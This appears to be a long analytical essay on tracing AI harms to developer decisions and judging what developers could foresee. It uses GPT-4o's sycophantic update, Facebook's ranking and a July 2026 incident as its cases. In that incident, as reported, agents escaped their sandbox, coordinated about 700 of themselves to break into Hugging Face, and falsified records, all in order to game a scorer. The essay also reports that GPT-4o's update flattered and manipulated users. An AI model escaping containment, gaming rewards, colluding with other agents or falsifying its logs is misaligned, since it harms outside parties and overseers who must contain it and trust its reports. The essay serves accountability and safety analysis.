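Testing a line in a system prompt takes little compute, but testing a reward or a dataset usually means training another copy of the model, as Betley's team did with secure code. For hallucination, a developer could train one copy with no penalty for wrong answers and another with a 3-point penalty, then count false statements and admissions of ignorance from both. Training runs also vary by chance, as the work on random seeds showed, so a difference between one pair of copies may not come from the penalty. A developer without the compute to train several pairs might use smaller models, or compare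 saved copies from before and after it changed the reward. Both tests are weaker, because smaller models can behave differently from large ones, and something besides the reward may have changed between the saved copies.

### Where tracing runs into trouble

Changing one decision to see whether a behaviour stops can mislead, because decisions interact. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes an AI's goals as generalisations from six sources: its training data, alignment training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. Suppose Grok's posts required both the retired instructions and something in its training. Deleting the instructions or changing the training would then stop the posts, so the people in charge of each could truthfully blame the other.

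The opposite case, where either the instructions or the training could have produced the posts alone, is more dangerous. Removing just one would change nothing, so an investigator who tested them separately would wrongly rule out both. Testing all four combinations (both present, each one alone, and neither) avoids this mistake. Six sources give 64 combinations even if each has only two settings, so in practice the investigator has to choose which ones to try.

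Sometimes the records needed for a test don't exist. A company may have retired the model, overwritten the system prompt or never logged the agent's actions. Harvard Magazine quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on agents that divide a task among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Anyone who investigates a harm should immediately ask the company to preserve the exact model, instructions, tools and logs. Even with full records, investigators will rarely be able to trace a harm to an individual parameter. In Hilbert's example of a health chatbot that provides dangerous misinformation, the decisions at several layers are clear, but none traces to a specific parameter or setting. An experiment can still show that a reward or a safeguard changes how often such answers appear.

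A decision can also pass the test without explaining much. If New York had never launched MyCity, the chatbot would not have given anyone bad advice, so the launch is a cause of every mistake it made, and so is the decision to build the model. It is more useful to ask how much a decision raised the chance of this kind of harm compared with a realistic alternative. For MyCity, the alternative might be a chatbot that answered questions about opening hours and sent people with legal questions to the official text.

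Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Suppose somebody gets hurt whenever an ordinary six-sided die comes up six five times in a row. The chance of this in five rolls is 1 in 7,776 with a fair die and 1 in 32 with a die weighted to show a six half the time. The maker of either die made the harm possible without choosing the rolls, but the maker who weighted the die made it 243 times as likely.

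A large company can't always excuse a harmful answer by saying it is unlikely in any one conversation. Hilbert puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 20 billion messages a week. At that volume, a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance per message would appear about 20,000 times a week.

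## Establishing what the developer knew before the harm

Tracing a harm to a decision doesn't show what the decision-makers expected. New York City chose to offer legal guidance through its MyCity chatbot. Officials may have known that it would sometimes invent the law, or they may never have considered the possibility. Calling the bad advice emergent doesn't show which is true, and how much blame they deserve depends heavily on the answer.

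### Four states of mind

Someone whose decision leads to harm may have wanted the harm, expected it without wanting it, failed to expect it when a competent person would have, or had no reasonable way to foresee it.

| State of mind | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A shop wants its chatbot to push the shop's own products on people who don't need them | A written instruction to do so |
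| Unintended but expected | A firm cuts testing short to beat a rival, knowing that some faults will get through | A memo from before the launch that names the risk |
| Unexpected but foreseeable | A developer rewards a chatbot for winning approval and never thinks of flattery | Published research on the danger, and no sign that the team considered it |
| Unforeseeable | In January 2025, a developer trains a model on faulty code and it starts recommending poison | Well-informed outsiders who fail to predict it |

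An accepted tradeoff is always unintended but expected.

These labels apply to particular people on a particular date. An engineer may expect a harm that the chief executive has never heard of, and a company that didn't expect a harm in March may know about it by June. An investigator therefore has to identify the decision, its date and the people who made it before choosing a label.

A company that couldn't have foreseen a particular harm can still be at fault for failing to prepare for surprises. Corcoran (2022), a consultant in healthcare economics, distinguishes "predictably unpredictable" results from radically unpredictable ones. Some surprises from a new AI model are of the first kind, so a company has little excuse for having no way to withdraw the model quickly.

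### How "unintended" came to suggest "unexpected"

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the "unanticipated consequences" of purposeful action. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) summarise the three obstacles to foresight he identified. People may lack the relevant knowledge. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. Or they may want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow, which Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

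Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended". Parvin and Pollock credit the policy scholar Frank de Zwart with tracing this change, and agree with him that it hides a distinction. A city that digs up a shopping street doesn't intend to reduce the shops' trade, but it knows it will. If people treat the two words as synonyms, they have no name for a harm that somebody didn't intend but expected when they went ahead. De Zwart thinks policy makers are often in this position, and that asking why they went ahead is harder and more important than pointing out the harm.

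Parvin and Pollock illustrate the problem with a conversation, a composite of several they have had, about centrally controlling a city's traffic. An enthusiast likes the plan because ambulances would get through faster. His colleague replies that it would allow mass surveillance, that a hacker could disrupt the whole city, and that patients might still wait for hours at the hospital. "Sure," the enthusiast says. "There are always unintended consequences." She has just listed these consequences, so he can hardly claim that nobody anticipated them.

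He also says that hospitals have a separate budget and that surveillance is a matter for policy makers. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", in which a designer claims authority over one small area and leaves everything else to others. Something similar can happen inside an AI company if the team that trains a chatbot on user ratings regards users' mental health as another team's job. An investigator should check whether any team had that job.

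A composite anecdote can't show how often people use the phrase to avoid blame, and "unintended" is often true. Parvin and Pollock accept that outsiders can't know a designer's intentions. They suggest questioning the claim that the designer couldn't have anticipated the harm instead, which is more practical because documents can show what people had been told.

### Known and unknown ignorance

A developer can be ignorant of a danger in several ways. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, distinguishes *conscious ignorance*, the things we know we don't know, from *opaque ignorance*, the things we don't know we don't know. To be consciously ignorant, a person must understand a question that has an answer, lack that answer, realise that they lack it, and believe that it exists. Columbus was not consciously ignorant of how far Japan was from the Canary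 Islands, because he understood the question but wrongly thought he knew the answer. The true distance was almost five times his figure.

Some opaque ignorance is easy to correct. Wilholt imagines an Aristotelian physicist who wrongly believes that mayflies have four legs and has never cared enough about insects to check. The same physicist can't sensibly ask what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because in his theory heavenly bodies move in circles by nature. Wilholt calls this second kind of ignorance *thoroughly opaque*, because the person's own concepts and beliefs stop them from asking the question or taking it seriously.

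A developer who writes, "We don't know whether this version flatters users more than the last one," is consciously ignorant, and launching anyway means accepting a known uncertainty. If nobody thought about flattery, the team's ignorance was opaque, meaning they didn't know they were missing something, but they could easily have found out by checking. A team that took high user ratings as proof that the model was fine held a mistaken belief, as Columbus did when he thought he had reached Asia.

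A developer has a strong case for calling a harm unforeseeable if it couldn't even have understood the question that would have revealed the risk. It can also have a case if it could have understood the question but had no reason to ask it. In January 2025, for example, any engineer could have understood the question of whether training a model on insecure code would make it recommend poison, but hardly anyone had a reason to ask.

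### How to build a dated list

To find out which kind of ignorance a company had, an investigator can list what people knew and when. The investigator first fixes the date of the decision, then lists everything relevant from before it: published research, internal tests, staff warnings, and earlier incidents at this company or elsewhere. For each item, the investigator records who wrote it, who received it, exactly what it predicted, and what the company decided next. Later discoveries go on a separate list because they may bear on a later decision, such as when to withdraw the product.

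Published research counts towards foreseeability even if nobody at the company read it. Showing that someone actually expected the harm requires further evidence, such as an email they answered or the minutes of a meeting they attended. A warning that never got past a junior tester does not show that the executives expected the harm.

The wording of each warning also matters, because "something feels wrong", "this version flatters people" and "this version may encourage someone in a crisis" are different predictions, and only the last describes a grave harm. The list should also include tests the company didn't run, whether anyone had proposed them, and how long they would have taken. The company's response to each warning is often the most revealing entry, since a team that runs a new test after a complaint is taking it more seriously than one that does nothing.

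### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in the people who judge their answers instead of giving better answers.

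OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, "can have unintended side effects". The point about side effects is true, but it doesn't show whether anyone had expected them. The second explanation, published on 2 May, was much more informative.

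OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

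Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. The combined reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 24% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 36% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

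Three changes that each added 12 points to the weight on ratings would look safe one at a time, but together they would make flattery the better strategy. A developer has to test the combination, and OpenAI did put the combined model through a review. The review had three parts that bear on flattery:

- *Offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good.
- In an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
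- Expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, disagreed with the numbers. Some thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

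Research from outside the company had already given good reason to test for flattery. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including two of OpenAI's. They also studied the human judgements that developers use in training and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

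A list that stops at the launch would look like this:

| Date | What people knew | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sharma and colleagues showed that human ratings can reward sycophancy | It still had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025 |
| February 2025 | The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, told them not to be sycophantic | It did not check this rule with a specific launch test |
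| Before 24 April 2025 (exact dates not published) | Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" | It did not make the risk part of the launch review |
| Shortly before 24 April 2025 | The measurements were good, but some expert testers were uneasy | It launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it |

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days after the launch, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

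The flattery was unintended, since OpenAI's rules prohibited it, but it was foreseeable. Sharma and colleagues had described the mechanism 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in this model. The severity was harder to predict because the earlier research had not covered ChatGPT's thumbs-up data or this mixture of rewards.

It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI *expected* the flattery. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. It also reported that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back each day. If the people who approved the launch had read such messages, the flattery looks more like an accepted tradeoff.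 The messages should be dated, so a court could determine whether they had.

Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had already sued in August, alleging that OpenAI rushed its safety testing to launch before Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. He died two weeks before the April 2025 update, so his parents' claim concerns earlier decisions and needs its own list of what OpenAI knew. But if the plaintiffs can prove that staff warned about sycophancy in 2024, those warnings also belong on the list for the April 2025 update.

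### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's ranking system shows how a company's state of mind can change while its product stays much the same. In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. It used a points system as a proxy for these interactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that a like earned one point, a reaction such as the angry face earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. People write long comments when they are furious as well as when they are delighted.

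According to The Washington Post, at least one employee had warned that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that this was possible. The warning was fairly specific, although it did not mention politics.

Facebook received more evidence after the change. In autumn 2018, the head of BuzzFeed told a Facebook official that divisive posts were now doing unusually well. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers described European political parties that had shifted towards negative posts because of the new ranking. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. A party that wants to attack its rivals has a motive for blaming Facebook, so its estimate is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

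Facebook's data scientists then proposed reducing the boost for posts the system predicted people would share widely. The company did this for posts about politics and health. According to an internal account of a meeting in April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase. Facebook has denied that its ranking was the source of the world's divisions. That may be true, but the ranking could still have made them worse.

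In January 2018, the angrier feed was unintended but foreseeable, and a few employees may have expected it. By April 2019, Facebook's own researchers had described it. After the meeting in 2020, Facebook was accepting any remaining effect on other topics as a tradeoff. Asking only whether Facebook expected the harm when it made the change would miss this later decision, which has the best evidence behind it.

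### Why the warnings look obvious afterwards

The main danger of this method is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes an experiment that measures this bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The British had more experience of fighting on the plains, while the Gurkhas knew the mountains.

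Five groups of 20 students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes of a war. One group did not know how the war had ended. Each of the other four read an extra sentence giving one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of the groups received a false ending.

| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
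| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different stories. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed a story had ended a certain way rated that ending as more likely than other students did. Their estimates were 10.8 percentage points higher on average, and the odds they gave the reported outcome were roughly double. The effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for AI investigations because the harms that attract attention are often strange.

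The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In the same way, a tester's remark that a chatbot feels slightly off can seem more important once people know what the chatbot did.

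Asking people to ignore the outcome doesn't remove hindsight bias. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and they still overestimated how much they would have known. In another, students overestimated what other people had known. An investigator who tries to imagine being at OpenAI on 23 April 2025 has to set aside what they know now and also judge what other people knew then.

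Fischhoff acknowledged that learning an outcome can sometimes justify a higher estimate, since it can reveal something about how such events work. Attempts to repeat his study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but the precautions against it take little effort.

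### Guarding against hindsight

The simplest precaution is to rely only on documents written before the decision. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." OpenAI's statement that its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check dates from 2 May, after the rollback, so it doesn't show that anyone understood this on 24 April. A training memo from earlier that month might. Interviews have the same weakness as later statements, because a tester who felt vaguely uneasy in April may sincerely remember giving a clear warning.

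The investigator should also count the warnings that proved groundless. Suppose a company has released 20 updates, two of which went badly, and its testers felt uneasy about both. The value of their unease as a warning depends on how they felt about the other 18. If they were uneasy about nine of those, only two of the 11 updates that worried them went badly, or 18%, compared with 10% of all updates. If they were uneasy about just one, two of the three updates that worried them went badly. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to earlier updates. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, chose which of the company's internal documents to copy, so warnings that proved groundless are probably missing from the public record.

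A weak warning can still justify a response that takes little effort. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update that had tested well "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but it could also have delayed the launch while someone wrote a test for flattery. After the rollback, it promised to add such tests to its launch process and to let some users try certain updates early. The investigator should therefore compare the strength of the warning with the work needed to check it, as well as with what the developer would have lost by cancelling the launch.

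The most direct precaution against hindsight is to ask outsiders to make the prediction. The investigator assembles the file as it stood on the day before the decision, including good test results and routine documents, because a file containing only warnings would reveal the outcome. Engineers who don't know the outcome then estimate the probability of each failure on a list of possibilities. The survey by Betley's team similarly asked people who didn't know the outcome to judge a list of possibilities. For a famous case such as GPT-4o, the investigator may have to disguise the company and the product. A second group that knows the outcome can make the same estimates, and the difference between the groups shows how much hindsight affects judgments of this case.

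If engineers who don't know the outcome put the chance of serious flattery at 40%, the company can't credibly claim that nobody could have predicted it. A low estimate is harder to interpret, because even a small chance of harm can matter when a product has many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so even a 5% chance of harming many of them would have justified an afternoon of testing.

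## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, judged step by step

The Hugging Face attack has several parts, so it is harder to judge than GPT-4o's flattery, which involved one behaviour and one launch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI and California's attorney general are each partly right about the attack. OpenAI describes one part of it as emergent and the whole as an unlikely coincidence. The attorney general, who has sued, says it was foreseeable.

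### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes that it thought would keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off some of the safeguards its products use, to measure what the models could do without them. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the models had instructions to hack, but nobody told them to leave the test or break into another company.

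Two reports from August 2026 reconstruct the rest. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the second report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July.

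According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

### How much outsiders have checked

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

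They concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI's staff responded, and they did not check OpenAI's report. Almost everything known about the training and the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Much of it embarrasses the company, which makes it easier to believe, but the company also chose what to leave out.

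The transcripts are imperfect evidence too. The three investigators could not read them all, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer and never a human reader.

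### Writing out the claim

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Written out so that someone could check it, the claim might read:

Nobody told the agents to contact one another or to attack Hugging Face. The combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages from other agents led them to do both. We did not expect this combination, but we should have if our staff had seen it before July. We are wrong about the cause if agents with solvable tasks behaved this way just as often.

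The first three sentences summarise OpenAI's position, and the last two are tests an investigator would add. OpenAI's figures support that position on the first test and count against it on the second.

### The message board

OpenAI's report calls the agents' message board "emergent", and the word fits. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login for the service, so they could read and write notes there without breaking into anything.

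The message board arose from the actions of many agents rather than one, and its effects in July were also collective. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours of the first message on the main July board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but produced information for the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. An investigator who read only one agent's transcript would miss most of the explanation, and a safety test that ran one agent at a time could not have produced the behaviour.

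How surprising the board seems depends on when the observer judges it and how much they know about the design. It is astonishing to someone who knows only that OpenAI was giving agents a hacking test, but less so to someone who also knows about the shared login and the training. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from that training when they improvised the messages. Even so, an engineer in April 2026 who listed everything that might go wrong with a store of software packages would probably not have written "agents use it to ask each other for help". Hindsight bias makes it easy to think otherwise now.

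OpenAI's responders found the board on 27 June. The company rebuilt the service in early July, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages in it. The people who had seen the June board could hardly have called the July one unimaginable.

### Cheating for reward

The agents used the board mainly to cheat. OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem, citing its own work from a decade ago, and says that every current leading language model does it. Nobody programmed the agents to cheat, but a developer who gives capable agents a score to maximise should expect some of them to try. OpenAI expected reward hacking in general, since it describes fighting it as a constant effort.

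The two reports differ about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. The investigators think the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

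The independent account deserves more weight because it is more detailed on this point and comes from people who read the agents' reasoning to investigate it. It also changes the remedy, because keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking. The attack was about equally foreseeable under either account, since stealing the answers and tampering with the scorer are both familiar kinds of reward hacking. OpenAI lists interference with grading as a known kind.

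### What the training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training runs and found that some had rewarded behaviour of this kind. The score in those runs depended on the result, however the agent had reached it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its interface offered no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI says that cases like this also earned a positive reward.

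OpenAI measured how often such behaviour occurred as training went on:

| Behaviour in training | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Cheating, such as finding answers on public websites | Rose |
| Probing systems outside the task | Rose |
| Unauthorised messages between agents, of any kind | Stayed roughly level |
| More serious unauthorised messages, such as passing data to other agents | Rose sharply |

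The cheating figure covers the several training runs that contributed to the attack, and each of the other figures comes from one run used to train the model that led it. The figures are better evidence of a mechanism than Alibaba's developers offered for their agent's cryptocurrency mining, because they show the behaviour increasing while the reward was in force. They aren't proof, because OpenAI has not described training a second copy without those rewards and so can't say how much of the increase the rewards caused. OpenAI also found the pattern with search methods it had improved once it knew what to look for, so the pattern's presence in the records doesn't show that anyone had noticed it at the time.

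OpenAI also briefly mentions that it trained the research model while the first message board was in use and agents had internet access they weren't allowed to have. If some of those training runs earned rewards with the board's help, leaving it in place in May and June may have taught the model to look for another board in July. OpenAI doesn't estimate how large this effect was.

### Impossible tasks and missing instructions

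The strongest support for OpenAI's explanation is that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model has ever solved, although these make up only 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If agents had turned to the board simply because they could, the two kinds of task should have been about equally likely to come up.

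Some of the tasks that were never solved may have been possible, but hard tasks also keep agents working for longer. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more than its products do. The choice of tasks and the length of the runs were both design decisions, at the levels Hilbert's scheme calls the objective and deployment. Nobody included the impossible tasks on purpose, but ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. It would be useful to know when they said so and whether anyone at OpenAI had read it before July.

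In the evaluation, the models ran with a short, generic system prompt. Codex, OpenAI's programming product, has a system prompt that encourages the model to stay within bounds. It also has its own *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the Codex harness and prompt could cut that rate to less than 1% of its level in the generic set-up.

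That is a large effect, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell which of them produced it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway, so it is a little odd that a reminder in the system prompt would stop them. An explicit rule may work where an inferred one doesn't, or the harness may have made most of the difference. Testing each change separately would show how much each contributed.

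OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters that block hacking requests, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if filters stop it from hacking. That reason doesn't obviously apply to an instruction to leave other people's computers alone.

### The warnings before 11 July

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to build the list an investigator needs. The third column separates what staff had seen at the time from what the company reconstructed later.

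| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who is reported to have noticed then | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent with an impossible training task tried to break into the internal service to reach the internet, and failed | Nobody | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents left the first notes for one another | Nobody | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly with information from the board | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time | No response reported |
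| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run searched the internal network and used the board | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | The responders advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded the service, and had already taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with fixes, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

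The entry for 27 June is the most damaging. By then, responders had linked the activity to a particular evaluation and had recognised the improvised board and the use of the service to get into the network. They could have recommended stopping the run, but they advised that this wasn't necessary, for reasons OpenAI doesn't give.

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate that the board existed or why the communication between agents mattered. But its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. Either the finding did not reach those leaders or it reached them in a form that didn't seem important. Either would be an ordinary organisational failure that has little to do with emergence.

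In July, OpenAI's staff closed the weakness that the agents had used, changed the shared login arrangements and reported the fault to the software's maker. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness, which nobody had known about. A competent developer could not have identified that weakness in advance, but it could have expected the agents to look for one, because they had done so in May and June and the repairs did nothing to change that tendency.

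Some warning signs also involved outsiders. In May, agents in training used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack and does not say that anyone noticed it at the time. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI's staff knew of either episode before 7 July, they had direct evidence that its agents would enter other organisations' systems. An episode they learned of only in August belongs on the separate list of later discoveries.

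Hindsight can also exaggerate the importance of the June alert, so an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts OpenAI had in the spring and what happened to them. This objection applies much less to the events of 5 July, because agents taking control of an internal service and disabling it can't have been routine.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has tested this claim, but it suggests that a realistic alternative existed, because OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of the agents its staff used for programming. It had mostly not applied the method to research runs like these.

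### How rare the coincidence was

OpenAI's report gives reasons to doubt that the three conditions were rare or independent of one another, so their coincidence may be less improbable than it sounds. The company had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. It says that in training runs of this size, it is difficult to make sure that every task can be solved as intended. All three conditions were therefore present in much of its work with this model.

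OpenAI chose to launch tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, which also made rare behaviour more likely to appear. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%. The others would then only need to find it.

The best argument against calling this combination "rare" is simply that the same three things had already come together twice. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file kept trying and then asked other agents for help, and the combination occurred again in June. By 7 July, a third occurrence would not have been surprising.

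### Why it surprised an expert

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that she had misunderstood the attack when she began. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers, but found 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to isolate. She had thought press reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled, and had assumed the agents were trying to get the answers. She had not foreseen that they would sacrifice their own tasks for the group, or put so much effort into falsifying their records.

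Cotra's surprise is informative because she works on this kind of risk. In her account, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file it was not supposed to see. In this case, hundreds of agents worked for days on shared projects that outlasted individual agents. The chief executive of Hugging Face had a similar reaction, saying that it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

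But Cotra formed her expectations from OpenAI's first announcement and from press reports. At the time, she didn't know about the boards in May and June or about the rewards in training. In the test that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed for artificial life, an observer's surprise counts only if the observer knows the design. Her reaction shows that an expert without inside information would not have predicted the scale of the attack, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's own staff could have.

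A blind forecast would test this while guarding against hindsight. An investigator would give security engineers OpenAI's file as it stood on the morning of 7 July, with the names disguised, and ask them to estimate four probabilities: that agents would leave the test environment again within a week, that they would communicate, that they would enter an outside company's systems, and that more than a hundred would do so together. Each estimate would probably be lower than the one before.

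### California's case and OpenAI's answer

California had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

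Part of the argument is strong, and it partly turns the emergence defence against the developer. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models did not behave predictably and could act destructively to finish a task. A developer who knows this can't rely on predicting what its models will do, and has to contain them well enough that a wrong prediction does no harm. Ronald and Sipper made much the same point about evolved robots in 2001, when they wrote of "unsurprising surprise". OpenAI's use of a sandbox suggests that it accepted this principle.

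The word "entirely" overstates how foreseeable the attack was, since everyone expected the cheating but apparently nobody expected 700 agents to cooperate. The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different states of mind, because someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may have accepted the risk, while someone who misses it never expected the harm. OpenAI's account of 27 June suggests that its responders saw the sign and its leaders missed it, and the state will need internal documents to prove anything stronger.

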